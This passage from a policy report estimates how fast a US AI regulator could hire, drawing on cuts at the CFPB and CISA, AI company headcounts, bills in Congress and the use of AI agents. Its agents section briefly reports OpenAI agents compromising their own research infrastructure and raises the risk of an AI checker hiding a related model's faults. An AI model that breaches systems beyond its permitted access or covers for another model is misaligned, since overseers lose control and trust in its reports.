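Independent funding did not prevent any of this. Congress does not vote on the bureau's budget each year, but it can change the funding formula, and in July 2025 it cut the cap by almost half. The new cap allowed $466.8 million for fiscal 2026, but the bureau said it needed $677.5 million to obey the injunction. The director can also decline to request money, as acting director Russell Vought did in February 2025. Cash reserves covered the shortfall at first. In March 2026 the government warned that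 the reserves would run out by the end of the year, but in July the bureau's finance chief told Jackson that the bureau could afford its current staff indefinitely.

### The CHIPS office and the cyber agency

The CHIPS subsidy office lost about a third of its staff in March 2025, mainly recent hires, even though it had received several years of subsidy money in advance and that money remained available. The press had reported in February that its parent agency, NIST, was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. NIST dismissed about 70, a count that may include some of the CHIPS staff.

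CISA lost more than 900 employees in 2025. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1,000 positions* (2025) describes a proposal to cut CISA's funded posts from about 3,732 to 2,649 in fiscal 2026. By December 2025 the agency had 2,389 employees, already fewer than the administration was asking Congress to approve.

CISA's leaders gave conflicting accounts of whether this was a problem. In November 2025 the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told staff that about 40% of posts in key areas were vacant and that the agency had to hire by the end of September 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Two months later he told a House committee that CISA had the staff it needed, Utility Dive reported. By March the next acting director was planning to hire more than 300 people. In June the homeland security secretary spoke of hiring roughly 600 over 12 months or more, once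 the Senate had confirmed a new director.

Even if CISA hired 600 people and nobody left, it would have 2,989 employees, 9% fewer than in January 2025. With 10% attrition, it would have about 2,750. The agency shrank in less than a year, but rebuilding will probably take until at least mid-2027, and many of the recruits will still be on probation then. In August, House Democrats asked GAO to study the cuts, according to Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026).

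### Which agencies governments cut

The consumer bureau fits well with David Lewis's finding that agencies are in more danger when their opponents take power. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found a similar pattern for federal programmes in "After Enactment" (2010). Programmes were more likely to end when the party make-up of Congress differed from that of the Congress that created them. CISA fits less well, because the president who cut it had also signed its founding law. All three cases are weak tests, because the administration was cutting most of the government at once.

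Legal form seems to have mattered more than funding. A 2004 study by Lewis found that agencies more insulated from presidential control lasted longer. The bureau lost much of its insulation in 2020, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will. But Congress had required the bureau to exist and perform specific duties, and Jackson's injunction rests on those requirements. Even Johnson, the president's nominee for director, told senators that the bureau is "a creature of statute" and declined to endorse closing it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Director Nominee Brian Johnson Won't Endorse Eliminating the CFPB* (2026).

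Legal recognition does not always protect an agency from being shut down. USAID ran most American foreign aid, and a 1998 law recognised it as a separate agency, but the administration shut down its aid operations in July 2025.

Among the three agencies, more independent funding did not mean smaller cuts. The bureau had the most independent funding but lost the largest known share of its staff, while CISA, which depends on yearly budgets, lost the smallest. Independent funding may still have helped, since the administration wanted to remove up to 90% of the bureau's staff and more than 60% were still there in July 2026.

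### The case for letting governments shrink agencies

Voters who elect a government to reduce regulation can reasonably expect it to do so. The Department of Justice argues that the law lets the bureau's director decide how many people to employ, and that the injunction has forced the current leadership to keep its predecessors' staffing choices for more than a year. Congress also cut the bureau's funding. It is more important that voters can restrain an AI regulator if it could stop a company from using its main product, because it would have more power than most agencies and might do its job badly.

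The bureau's defenders reply that the president cannot use layoffs to abolish an agency that Congress created by law. According to Courthouse News, their lawyer told the full appeals court that rebuilding an agency would take a very long time and that consumers would go without help in the meantime. CISA's attempt to rehire supports the claim that rebuilding takes a long time.

The democratic argument against permanently fixing an agency's size is strong, but it is much weaker against requiring a government to explain a large cut and wait before making it. If a law required 90 days' notice to Congress before a regulator cut more than a fifth of its staff, a new government could still make the cut, but Congress would have time to object and the regulator would have time to hand over its work.

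### Protective designs and their costs

Congress could set a minimum number of staff in law. The minimum should cover only qualified evaluators and inspectors, because the regulator could otherwise meet it by keeping administrators and dismissing evaluators. The law must also say who can sue if the number falls too low, because the panel that ruled against the bureau's defenders in August 2025 held that employees had to take their claims to the employment board and that the other plaintiffs had no right to sue. Even an enforceable minimum cannot produce recruits, and it could keep people in posts that the regulator no longer needs.

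Multi-year funding protects against government shutdowns and late budgets, but Congress can take back whatever the agency has not spent, as it did with two-thirds of the tax agency's extra money. A reserve worth about a year's spending would leave Congress less to take back than a ten-year fund would. The drawback of either is that Congress has less control over the regulator from year to year.

Growing in stages avoids a conspicuous jump in the budget and gives experienced staff more time to train recruits, but it can leave more people on probation when a hostile government takes office. Suppose a regulator wants 500 staff, nobody leaves, and such a government takes office after two years. If the regulator hires everyone in the first year, all of them will have had time to finish a one-year probation. If it hires 250 people a year, half will still be on probation. A regulator should therefore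 hire as fast as its training capacity allows at first and slow down in the year before a new president could take office.

Permanent posts are harder to cut than fixed-term ones, but they also make it harder to remove weak performers and may not appeal to researchers who only want to spend two years in government. A reasonable compromise is to give permanent posts to the senior evaluators who train everyone else. Staff who transfer from other agencies usually bring their tenure and years of service with them, so they would be harder to dismiss. In a layoff, though, they could be kept ahead of the AI specialists the regulator had worked hardest to recruit.

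Spreading expertise across national laboratories, universities and non-profits means some of it survives if the regulator shrinks. But outside experts take staff time to oversee and have no legal power to inspect a company. A hostile government can also cancel their contracts, as happened at the consumer bureau, where Jackson also had to bar the bureau from destroying its records. An AI regulator could cheaply reduce the risk of losing its records by keeping copies of its tests and results at a national laboratory, where a later government could find them.

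## Growth of AI companies as a benchmark

Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, so on average it tripled every year. It hires from the same small group of specialists that an AI regulator would need. A government might therefore conclude from AI companies' growth that a regulator could grow just as quickly, or that it has to.

### Headcounts since 2023

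The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the filing lists roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Earlier counts come from The Information, a technology news site.

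OpenAI's figures are less certain. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined in May 2024 and left about a year later, wrote in "Reflections on OpenAI" (2025) that the company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in that time. Fortune (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year. According to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026), the Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

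The growth rates in the table follow from the headcounts. Cohere is a smaller developer of language models.

| Company and period | Staff | Yearly growth | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to December 2023 | 85 to 300 | about 250% | Press |
| Anthropic, to December 2024 | 300 to 940 | about 210% | Press, then filing |
| Anthropic, to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | about 170% | Filing |
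| OpenAI, February to December 2023 | 375 to 770 | about 140% | Press |
| OpenAI, to mid-2025 | 770 to over 3,000 | about 150% | Press, then former employee |
| OpenAI, to March 2026 | 3,000 to 4,500 | about 70% | Former employee, then unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, plan for December 2026 | 4,500 to 8,000 | about 110% | Unnamed sources |
| Cohere, January to December 2023 | 150 to 275 | about 80% | Press |

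Counts of Anthropic's staff in the first half of 2026 differ too much to show whether its growth was speeding up or slowing down. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (englundmacro, 2026), a blog post that reproduces part of a Bloomberg column, gives that figure for February. *Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart, gives around 3,000 for May, and Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 4,747 for June. From then until the end of September, Anthropic added more than 500 people a month if Palazzolo's count is right, but fewer than 200 if Revelio Labs' is. Revelio Labs estimates headcounts from outside data, and its figure for 2023 is 617, twice the press count, so its counts may include people Anthropic does not employ.

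For a while, AISI's technical staff grew about as fast in percentage terms as OpenAI did in 2023. But AISI's growth slowed sharply once it had about 90 technical staff, whereas Anthropic went from 85 total employees to 300 in a year.

Anthropic had far more money than AISI, but funding is a poor predictor of staff growth among AI companies. By late 2023, OpenAI had raised $11 billion and Synthesia, which makes video software, had raised $156 million. According to The Information, both had slightly more than doubled their staff that year.

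### How the companies hired so quickly

Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, about $2.6 billion more than a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Pay in shares made up $1.9 billion of the increase. Paying in shares lets a company hire ahead of its income, because it dilutes existing shareholders' stakes instead of using cash. It also helps retain employees, who usually earn their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave.

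The companies also make decisions quickly, which is why AISI's candidates expected to start within about a week of applying. OpenAI's plan for 2026 meant hiring about 12 people a day, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. That is about 17 per working day, plus replacements for anyone who left.

The companies can hire at this pace and still interview candidates thoroughly because they already have thousands of employees to share the work. OpenAI's interview guide describes four to six hours of final interviews. If OpenAI gives five hours to each of three finalists for every post, its 3,500 planned hires would take 52,500 hours, a year's work for about 30 people and less than 1% of its staff time. A regulator that filled 180 technical posts the same way would need 2,700 hours. If ten experienced evaluators did the interviews, they would spend 15%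 of their working year on them.

Some companies take on people who already work together. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders came from OpenAI. In February 2025 OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which had about 100 employees in 2026. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, another AI start-up, in 2024. A company that takes over a whole team gets some of the shared experience that Penrose thought a firm could not hire, although the team still has to learn how its new employer works.

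Individual recruits often come from rivals too, partly because employees recommend former colleagues. CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) describes several senior examples. These moves raise one company's headcount without adding anyone to the industry, so the total supply of AI specialists grows more slowly than the fastest-growing companies. Hiring from rivals can also lead to lawsuits. According to 智东西's Chinese news article *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), Apple was suing OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, accusing them of taking trade secrets.

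OpenAI also tolerated a lot of disorder. French-Owen recalls three or four competing prototypes of its coding tool, Codex, before the launch. American companies can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so a bad hire is easier to undo and managers can make offers when they are less sure of a candidate.

### Signs of strain

French-Owen, who gives the most direct account of the effects of rapid hiring, writes that it broke OpenAI's internal communication, reporting lines and hiring process, among other things. After about a year he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues, so there were more than two newer employees for each one who had been there as long as he had. This is only one person's account, and he admired much of what he saw. At Anthropic, steady growth between the two dates in its filing would mean at least 1.7 people with under a year's service for each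 longer-serving colleague by September 2026. The equivalent figure for AISI's technical staff was 1.4 in August 2025.

Senior departures are weaker evidence. At least 11 senior people left OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026, according to 智东西, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. The article links the departures to a change of strategy, in which OpenAI cut back work on video, hardware and science to focus on products for businesses. One executive left for health reasons. Anthropic was growing faster, yet all seven of its co-founders were still due to share control of the company after its share sale. Fast growth does not necessarily drive leaders out, though a large ownership stake gives founders a strong reason to stay.

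The best-known safety complaints concern how fast companies release products rather than how fast they hire. Jan Leike, who led research at OpenAI on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week. A member of the testing team denied skipping any tests but told the newspaper that the process had been intense and the team did not want to repeat it. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might slow its most advanced work after researchers raised safety concerns, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026).

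None of this shows that hiring more slowly would have made the companies safer. A larger testing team might have made the GPT-4o tests less rushed. But a regulator that had to approve models by a fixed date with too few trained staff would also be tempted to shorten its tests.

### What a regulator could copy

Of the AI companies' hiring practices, fast decisions would be the easiest for a regulator to copy. If interviewers score candidates on the day of the interview and one named official can approve an offer, a good candidate would not have to wait weeks for an answer. Security checks would still take months, but the regulator could make its offer before another employer did. It would have to reserve its experts' time for interviews in advance, because otherwise the experts would fit interviews around their other work.

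Referrals are compatible with hiring on merit if they only affect who applies. The regulator can ask its evaluators to suggest former colleagues, then give every applicant the same test and keep the person who made the referral off the hiring panel. Recording its reasons for each choice would help it answer suspicions of favouritism like those at the CFPB.

Companies also prepare for growth in ways unrelated to personnel law. OpenAI made room for its growing staff by taking new offices in San Francisco, which brought its space there to more than a million square feet. The NRC, by contrast, ran short of space when it expanded.

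A regulator can't copy some other advantages of AI companies. It has no shares to offer recruits. It can't hire a friend of the director after an informal chat, because other applicants have a right to fair treatment and a company under investigation could use the appointment to attack the regulator's findings. It also can't drop work as easily as OpenAI could drop its video project, because an agency that stops carrying out a legal duty can expect a lawsuit or a hearing in Congress.

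### The companies missing from the comparison

The companies in the table are famous because they succeeded. The Information's counts come from an article about a hiring boom, which was unlikely to include a shrinking developer. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and lost most of its staff to Microsoft the following year. Start-ups that expand early also seem more likely to fail, according to Lee and Kim's study of job advertisements.

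Suppose ten companies each start the year with 100 employees. Three of them triple in size and seven close. The survivors have grown by 200%, but the group has shrunk from 1,000 employees to 900. Investors can accept those odds because three large successes may pay for seven failures. A government that creates one AI regulator has only one attempt, and nobody can take over the regulator's work if it collapses during a slowdown.

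The survivors' growth rates therefore show how fast a company can grow under very favourable conditions. They don't predict how fast a new company will grow, even one with plenty of money.

### How much a regulator has to keep up with

A regulator can oversee companies without repeating all their work. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each US nuclear power plant, and a typical plant employs 500 to 800 people, so it has at least one inspector for every 250 to 400 workers. The inspectors watch a sample of the work, such as a test of a safety pump, and the plant's own staff check the rest.

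At the same ratio, Anthropic's 5,300 employees would need 13 to 21 resident inspectors, and the 4,500 people OpenAI reportedly had in March 2026 would need 11 to 18. But resident inspectors rely on many colleagues elsewhere in the agency. If the country's 54 or so plants employ about 650 people each, they have some 35,000 workers. The NRC had 2,640 staff before it began expanding again in 2023, which would be one for every 13 of those workers. At that ratio, an AI regulator would need about 740 people for these two companies alone. That is probably too many, since some NRC staff oversee other things, such as nuclear materials in hospitals, and many employees of AI companies work in sales. A regulator of 500 would fall within the wide range between a few dozen resident inspectors and a staff of 740.

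Headcount is also a poor measure of how much there is to inspect. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, so each employee now accounts for much more use of its models. Anthropic warns in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with AI agents, and inspectors would have the same difficulty unless AI could do some of their checking. Computing power is easier to oversee than its scale suggests, because an auditor could account for much of it by tracing a few large contracts. One equipment lease will cost Anthropic about $125 billion over five years, equal to a fifth of its $637 billion in computing commitments.

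For common breaches, the number of checks a regulator needs hardly depends on a company's size. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Suppose 6% of a company's customer accounts break a rule. An inspector who examines 50 accounts at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.94^50), whether the company has 10,000 accounts or a million. If only one account in 1,000 broke the rule, the inspector would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling fails if the company can hide records or if a single missed case could be catastrophic.

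Evaluators therefore have to test every new frontier model for the most serious dangers, and that work grows with the number of such models. Anthropic launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026, according to the Bloomberg column, but most of them would not need a full evaluation. A pause on new models would further reduce the number of full evaluations needed, even if the companies kept hiring sales staff. A regulator that tried to match their headcount growth during the pause would be keeping up with hiring that doesn't add to its evaluation work.

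## Estimating a sustainable growth rate for an AI regulator

Suppose an AI regulator begins a two-year slowdown with 100 experienced technical staff. As a first estimate, the growth formula *g* = *k/T* − *a* implies that it will have 100 × e^(2*g*) experienced staff at the end, not counting newcomers.

All the inputs below are illustrative.

| | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
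| Newcomers per experienced employee (*k*) | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Assimilation time (*T*) | 1 year | 0.75 years | 0.75 years |
| Attrition (*a*) | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Growth rate (*g*) | 0.133 | 0.517 | 1.233 |
| Experienced staff after two years | 131 | 281 | about 1,180 |
| Newcomers at that point | 44 | about 140 | about 1,180 |

The high result is nine times the low one, although no input differs by more than a factor of three. Small errors in the inputs matter because growth compounds. The next table shows variations on the central case.

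| Change to the central case | Experienced staff after two years |
|---|---|
| No change | 281 |
| The first recruits arrive six months late | 217 |
| Newcomers take a year to learn the job | 201 |
| Both of these | 169 |
| Attrition doubles to 30% | 208 |
| One newcomer for every three experienced employees | 180 |
| Recruits arrive in groups and take exactly nine months | 180 |

The six-month delay means the regulator ends up with 64 fewer experienced people, even if nobody leaves while it waits. With 15% attrition during the wait, it would end up with 201.

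The last row may be the most realistic version of the central case, since it corrects for the formula's overly optimistic training times. If 50 people start on the first day and all take nine months to train, the regulator gains no experienced staff until month nine. It can then take on a second group of 70, and a third group of 97 at month 18. The third group is still in training when the slowdown ends.

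### What comparable bodies achieved

The next table applies growth rates from earlier cases to a regulator that starts with 100 people. The headcounts for those cases are totals, so the last column estimates how many people would be experienced, with at least nine months' service by month 24. It counts everyone in post by month 15 and assumes that 15% of them leave each year.

| Body and period | Growth | Total staff after two years | Experienced staff |
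|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 2006–07 | 5% to 6% a year | 111 | 96 |
| EU AI Office, 2025–26 | 12% a year | 125 | 103 |
| AISI since August 2025, if it now has 100 technical staff | 13% a year | 128 | 104 |
| CFPB, fiscal 2012–13 | 46%, then 38% | 201 | 142 |
| AISI, May 2024 to August 2025 | four people a month | 196 | 143 |
| AISI since August 2025, if it now has 130 technical staff | 55% a year | 240 | 155 |
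| Anthropic, 2023–24 | about 250%, then 210% | 1,106 | 420 |

Anthropic's record shows that the high case is possible, but only for a company that can pay in shares and hire from its rivals. To match it, a regulator would have to recruit more than 2,300 technical people in two years. The NRC's record is also a poor guide because it could understate how fast a regulator can grow, since the NRC's plan did not require it to grow much faster than it did. The EU AI Office could hire only EU citizens and left senior posts empty for long periods. A new regulator could avoid both problems.

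AISI's fast period is the best match, because it was hiring the same kind of specialist and had unusual freedom in hiring. The table uses the number of people AISI added each month rather than its growth rate of 140% a year, because it grew at that rate from a base of about 30. A team of 100 would have to add 140 people in a year to match that rate, which is probably more than AISI hired for its whole technical staff in its first two years. The CFPB started larger and could recruit people who already knew bank supervision, but its hiring figures give almost the same result.

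A reasonable estimate is therefore that the regulator would have about 140 experienced technical staff after two years, with about 55 more in training. The plausible range is roughly 100 to 155. Reaching the central case's figure of 281 would require total staff to grow by 68% a year, which no government body in the table managed from a base of 100 or more staff.

At AISI's pace of four people a month, a regulator that started with 100 experienced staff would still have only about 100 experienced staff after one year, because recruits from the first few months would barely have replaced those who left. It would have about 186 experienced staff after three years. Its total headcount would reach 180, enough for a regulator of 500, in month 20, but it would not have 180 people who could work unaided until almost the end of the third year.

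### Smaller and larger starting teams

One hundred experienced people is a generous starting point. CAISI's budget would pay for 28 to 42, and METR employs 30. The table therefore also includes a regulator that starts with 30, and one that adds 30 evaluators transferred from other agencies and 20 people on two-year secondments.

| Starting staff | Low case | Central case | High case | At four more people a month |
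|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 131 | 281 | about 1,180 | 143 |
| 30 | 39 | 84 | about 350 | 80 |
| 80, including transfers and secondees | 104 | 225 | about 940 | 125 |

For a team of 30, the central case is close to AISI's growth from just over 30 technical staff to more than 100 in 25 months, though many of AISI's recruits already knew the work.

The value of the 50 extra people depends on what limits growth. If training is the limit, each of them can help train others, and the regulator ends up with 141 more experienced staff than it would without them. If suitable candidates are the limit, the extra trainers have too few people to train, and the gain is only about 45. The regulator also loses up to 20 people when the loans end. Secondees are still worth having because they can work during the first year, when a new team is weakest.

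### What the bills in Congress would pay for

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, put the average cost of a NIST employee at $250,000 for 2025 (CBO 2024). IFP's figure of $350,000 for a technical employee includes overheads, so the table uses it for the first two bills, on the assumption that all their funding goes to these employees and their overheads.

| Proposal | Money a year | Technical staff it would pay for | Help with hiring |
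|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 57 | Special pay for up to 15 experts |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | $100 million | about 285 | Special pay for technical experts |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | None authorised | – | None |
| H.R. 7003, on export controls | about $10 million | 25 | Authority to hire up to 25 experts |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI's work into law under a slightly different name. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to set up the centre within 60 days and appoint its director within three months. The centre could pay its 15 special experts as much as the vice-president earns. It would have no regulatory powers, and the law would expire after five years.

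This bill provides too little money for a regulator. A team that started with 30 people and added four a month would have 126 after two years and cost about $44 million a year, more than twice what the bill authorises. The bill's sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed amendments to authorise $100 million and remove the cap on experts. He withdrew both in June 2026 because nobody yet knew the right numbers, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

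The $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft is more than the regulator could spend on technical staff in its first two years. Even a technical team that started with 100 people would have 196 after two years, costing $69 million. The rest could pay for contractors, computing and support staff. A complete regulator of 500 people would cost about $143 million, assuming $350,000 for each of 180 technical employees and $250,000 for each of the other 320.

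Under the draft, the centre would also license private organisations to audit AI companies, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The auditors would need many of the same specialists as the centre. A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the bill would be "just words on paper" without enough federal workers.

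The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has a wider gap between duties and staff. It would make a new under secretary of commerce responsible for licensing auditors, receiving incident reports and advising on emergency orders to suspend models. The under secretary would also have to write three sets of rules within 180 days (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). But the bill as introduced authorises no money and gives no special hiring powers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

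Federal hiring takes 101 days on average, so staff whose posts opened on the day the bill became law would arrive with 79 days left to draft the rules, publish them for comment and answer the comments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that creating an agency could take years and that an AI regulator would have to revise its rules often. The quickest remedy would be to give the job to CAISI, which already has some staff.

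The CBO's estimates for narrower bills suggest that a regulator will need to budget for more than salaries. For H.R. 7003, CBO expects up to 25 experts at the export-control bureau to cost about $10 million a year, including other administrative costs. For a bill on sharing information about threats to AI models, CBO (2026) expects only five more employees but $35 million of spending by 2031, partly on online platforms.

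Some laws would need fewer staff at first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes authorising only developers who accept oversight. These developers would notify the government before a large training run, report on their security and share their safety test results. A few dozen people could probably receive and check those filings, but the agency would need evaluators to verify the test results.

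A regulator that started with 30 people and added four a month would have about 59 experienced staff after 18 months, when most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect. At the ratio used in nuclear power plants, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would need 24 to 39 resident inspectors, leaving 20 to 35 experienced staff to test models, train recruits and oversee every other company. By contrast, a blunt pause would need few evaluators, because the regulator would mainly have to check that companies were not training new models.

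Comparing the proposals on paper can hide these differences. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives credit to laws that specify dedicated funding and require technical, legal and ethical expertise. A law could meet both criteria and still provide only a tenth of the staff its duties require.

### AI agents as extra capacity

A regulator might need fewer people if AI did part of their work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its AI agents had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them, measured by how long a person would take, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months'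 access to frontier agents.

Part of the improvement in these results could come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The agents' results also vary greatly between tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. OpenAI's researchers complained of agents' poor research judgement and of "AI slop".

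How much time AI agents save depends on how long people take to check the agents' work. If an evaluator gives an agent 100 three-hour tasks and it completes 46, the agent saves 138 hours before checking. At half an hour per task, checking all 100 takes 50 hours, which leaves a saving of 88. If checking takes an hour per task, the saving falls to 38 hours, and above about 83 minutes per task, checking takes more time than the agent saves. On tasks like these, 143 experienced staff using agents could do the work of about 202 people with half-hour checks, or about 164 with one-hour checks.

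Agents therefore take up experienced people's time, as newcomers do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by helping people to check, and the same applies to a regulator.

Agents also cost a lot. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. At that rate, each person would use $552,000 of AI over 230 working days, more than the $350,000 it costs to employ a technical specialist. The total for 300 staff would be about $166 million. For the 180 technical staff in a regulator of 500, it would be $99 million, almost the whole yearly sum in the Great American AI Act draft.

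The regulator could spend much less. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median in mid-August at just over $600 a day, which would come to about $41 million for 300 staff. But use is rising so fast that any estimate will soon be out of date. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* also values this use at list prices, and a large customer might negotiate a discount. A regulator should budget for agents as it does for contractors, and pay for heavy use only where it has measured the time saved.

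A government office would probably also adopt agents more slowly than OpenAI did. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) finds that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses its agent tool, but that use elsewhere is lower and more uneven. If a slowdown stopped companies from improving their models, the regulator could not count on its agents getting better each month.

### Which work to delegate

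Repetitive work with a clear right answer is the best place to start using agents. They can run standard tests, watch for failed runs, search model transcripts for signs of cheating and check that companies' filings are complete. They can also help the 320 people outside the technical teams. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's average lawyer or recruiter now produces more than 85% of their AI-generated text with its agent tool, though this figure measures use rather than the quality of the results.

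People still have to choose what to test, judge surprising results and decide what to order a company to do. US policy already requires federal agencies to keep human oversight of any AI system whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant legal or safety effects, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026). An official who approves hundreds of AI-written findings a week without time to read them would formally comply with that rule but would not actually be overseeing the system.

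The best agents come from the companies that the regulator would oversee. A company that hosts the regulator's agent could see the regulator's test questions, change the model without warning or cut off access during a dispute. A model used to test a closely related one may also share its blind spots, or might hide its faults if neither is properly under human control. This last risk is hard to measure, but on 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

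A regulator can reduce these risks by running models on government computers and never relying solely on a company's own model to check that company. It could use openly available models for its most secret tests, although the best of these are less capable than the best closed models. It should also practise working without each supplier for a day or two, since a regulator that needs a company's help to test models is in a weak position to punish that company.

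### Whether an emergency would lift the limits

The strongest case for faster growth is that governments act differently in a crisis, as the TSA's hiring drive showed. In an emergency, Congress could approve funding in days, waive hiring rules and let people start work before they received their clearances. A serious AI incident might also persuade some specialists who would otherwise have refused to join.

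A slowdown could free up candidates, because some researchers would have less to do if their companies could not train new models. More than 1,000 employees have already signed a letter in favour of pacing AI development. The regulator would still have to deal with recruits' shares in their former companies and loyalties to them, but it might attract twice as many suitable people as AISI did. At eight more people a month, a team of 100 would have about 197 experienced staff after two years instead of 143.

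That is a large gain, but it would leave the regulator well short of the central case's 281. AISI's pace already reflects political urgency and exemptions from normal hiring rules. Emergency powers also do little to shorten the time it takes to learn the job, and ICE trained officers faster in 2025 mainly by teaching them less.

### Whether a small elite team would be enough

The opposite argument is that a regulator needs only a few outstanding people. Talent matters a great deal in model evaluation, and a small team needs little coordination. Fifteen excellent evaluators could probably find more serious problems than 60 average ones.

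But they could not cover everything. Even METR's 30 staff focus almost entirely on what frontier models can do as agents, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. If a full evaluation took five people six weeks, a team of 15 could complete at most 26 a year. That would leave no time for inspecting companies, training recruits or giving evidence in court. If three people resigned, the regulator would lose a fifth of its capacity.

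Whether a small team is enough therefore depends on the type of slowdown. During a short pause on new models, 15 to 30 strong evaluators might be able to test the existing models while other staff checked that companies kept to the pause. A team that size could not audit how several companies divide their computing power or enforce a legal limit on risk. A regulator that needs more staff for this work should still hire its best people first, because they will choose and train everyone else.

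### A checklist for each hiring wave

A regulator can hire in waves, for example every six to nine months, and check before each one whether it can absorb more people, so it does not have to settle its final size at the start. The thresholds below are judgements based on the examples and cases so far, and the regulator should adjust them once it has its own data.

| Check | Go | Stop |
|---|---|---|
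| Newcomers per experienced employee in each team, including the new wave | 0.5 or fewer | More than 0.7 |
| Progress of people hired nine months ago | At least three-quarters work without regular help | Fewer than half do |
| Wait for a senior colleague to review a report | Under two weeks | Over four weeks |
| Experienced staff who leave, as a yearly rate | Under 15% | Over 25% |
| Funding | A year's pay and computing costs in hand | Depends on a budget that Congress has not passed |
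| Supervision | Every recruit has a named trainer and a first task | Some recruits have no trainer |
| Access | Computers, desks and any necessary clearances or waivers are ready | More than one recruit in ten could not start work |
| AI agents | Staff recheck a sample of their work and know the error rate | Nobody has measured the error rate |

One "stop" should be enough to postpone that team's wave. The other teams can go ahead, unless the problem is money. If a result falls between the two columns, the regulator can halve the wave and check again after three months. It should keep interviewing during a postponement, so that it has a list of suitable candidates when the team is ready.

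The director should publish the results of each check along with the hiring figures. Otherwise Congress will judge progress by headcount alone, and the director will be under pressure to hire a wave of staff that the regulator cannot train. If a legal deadline rules out waiting, the director should ask Congress to postpone some of the regulator's duties before lowering the standard for a qualified evaluator.
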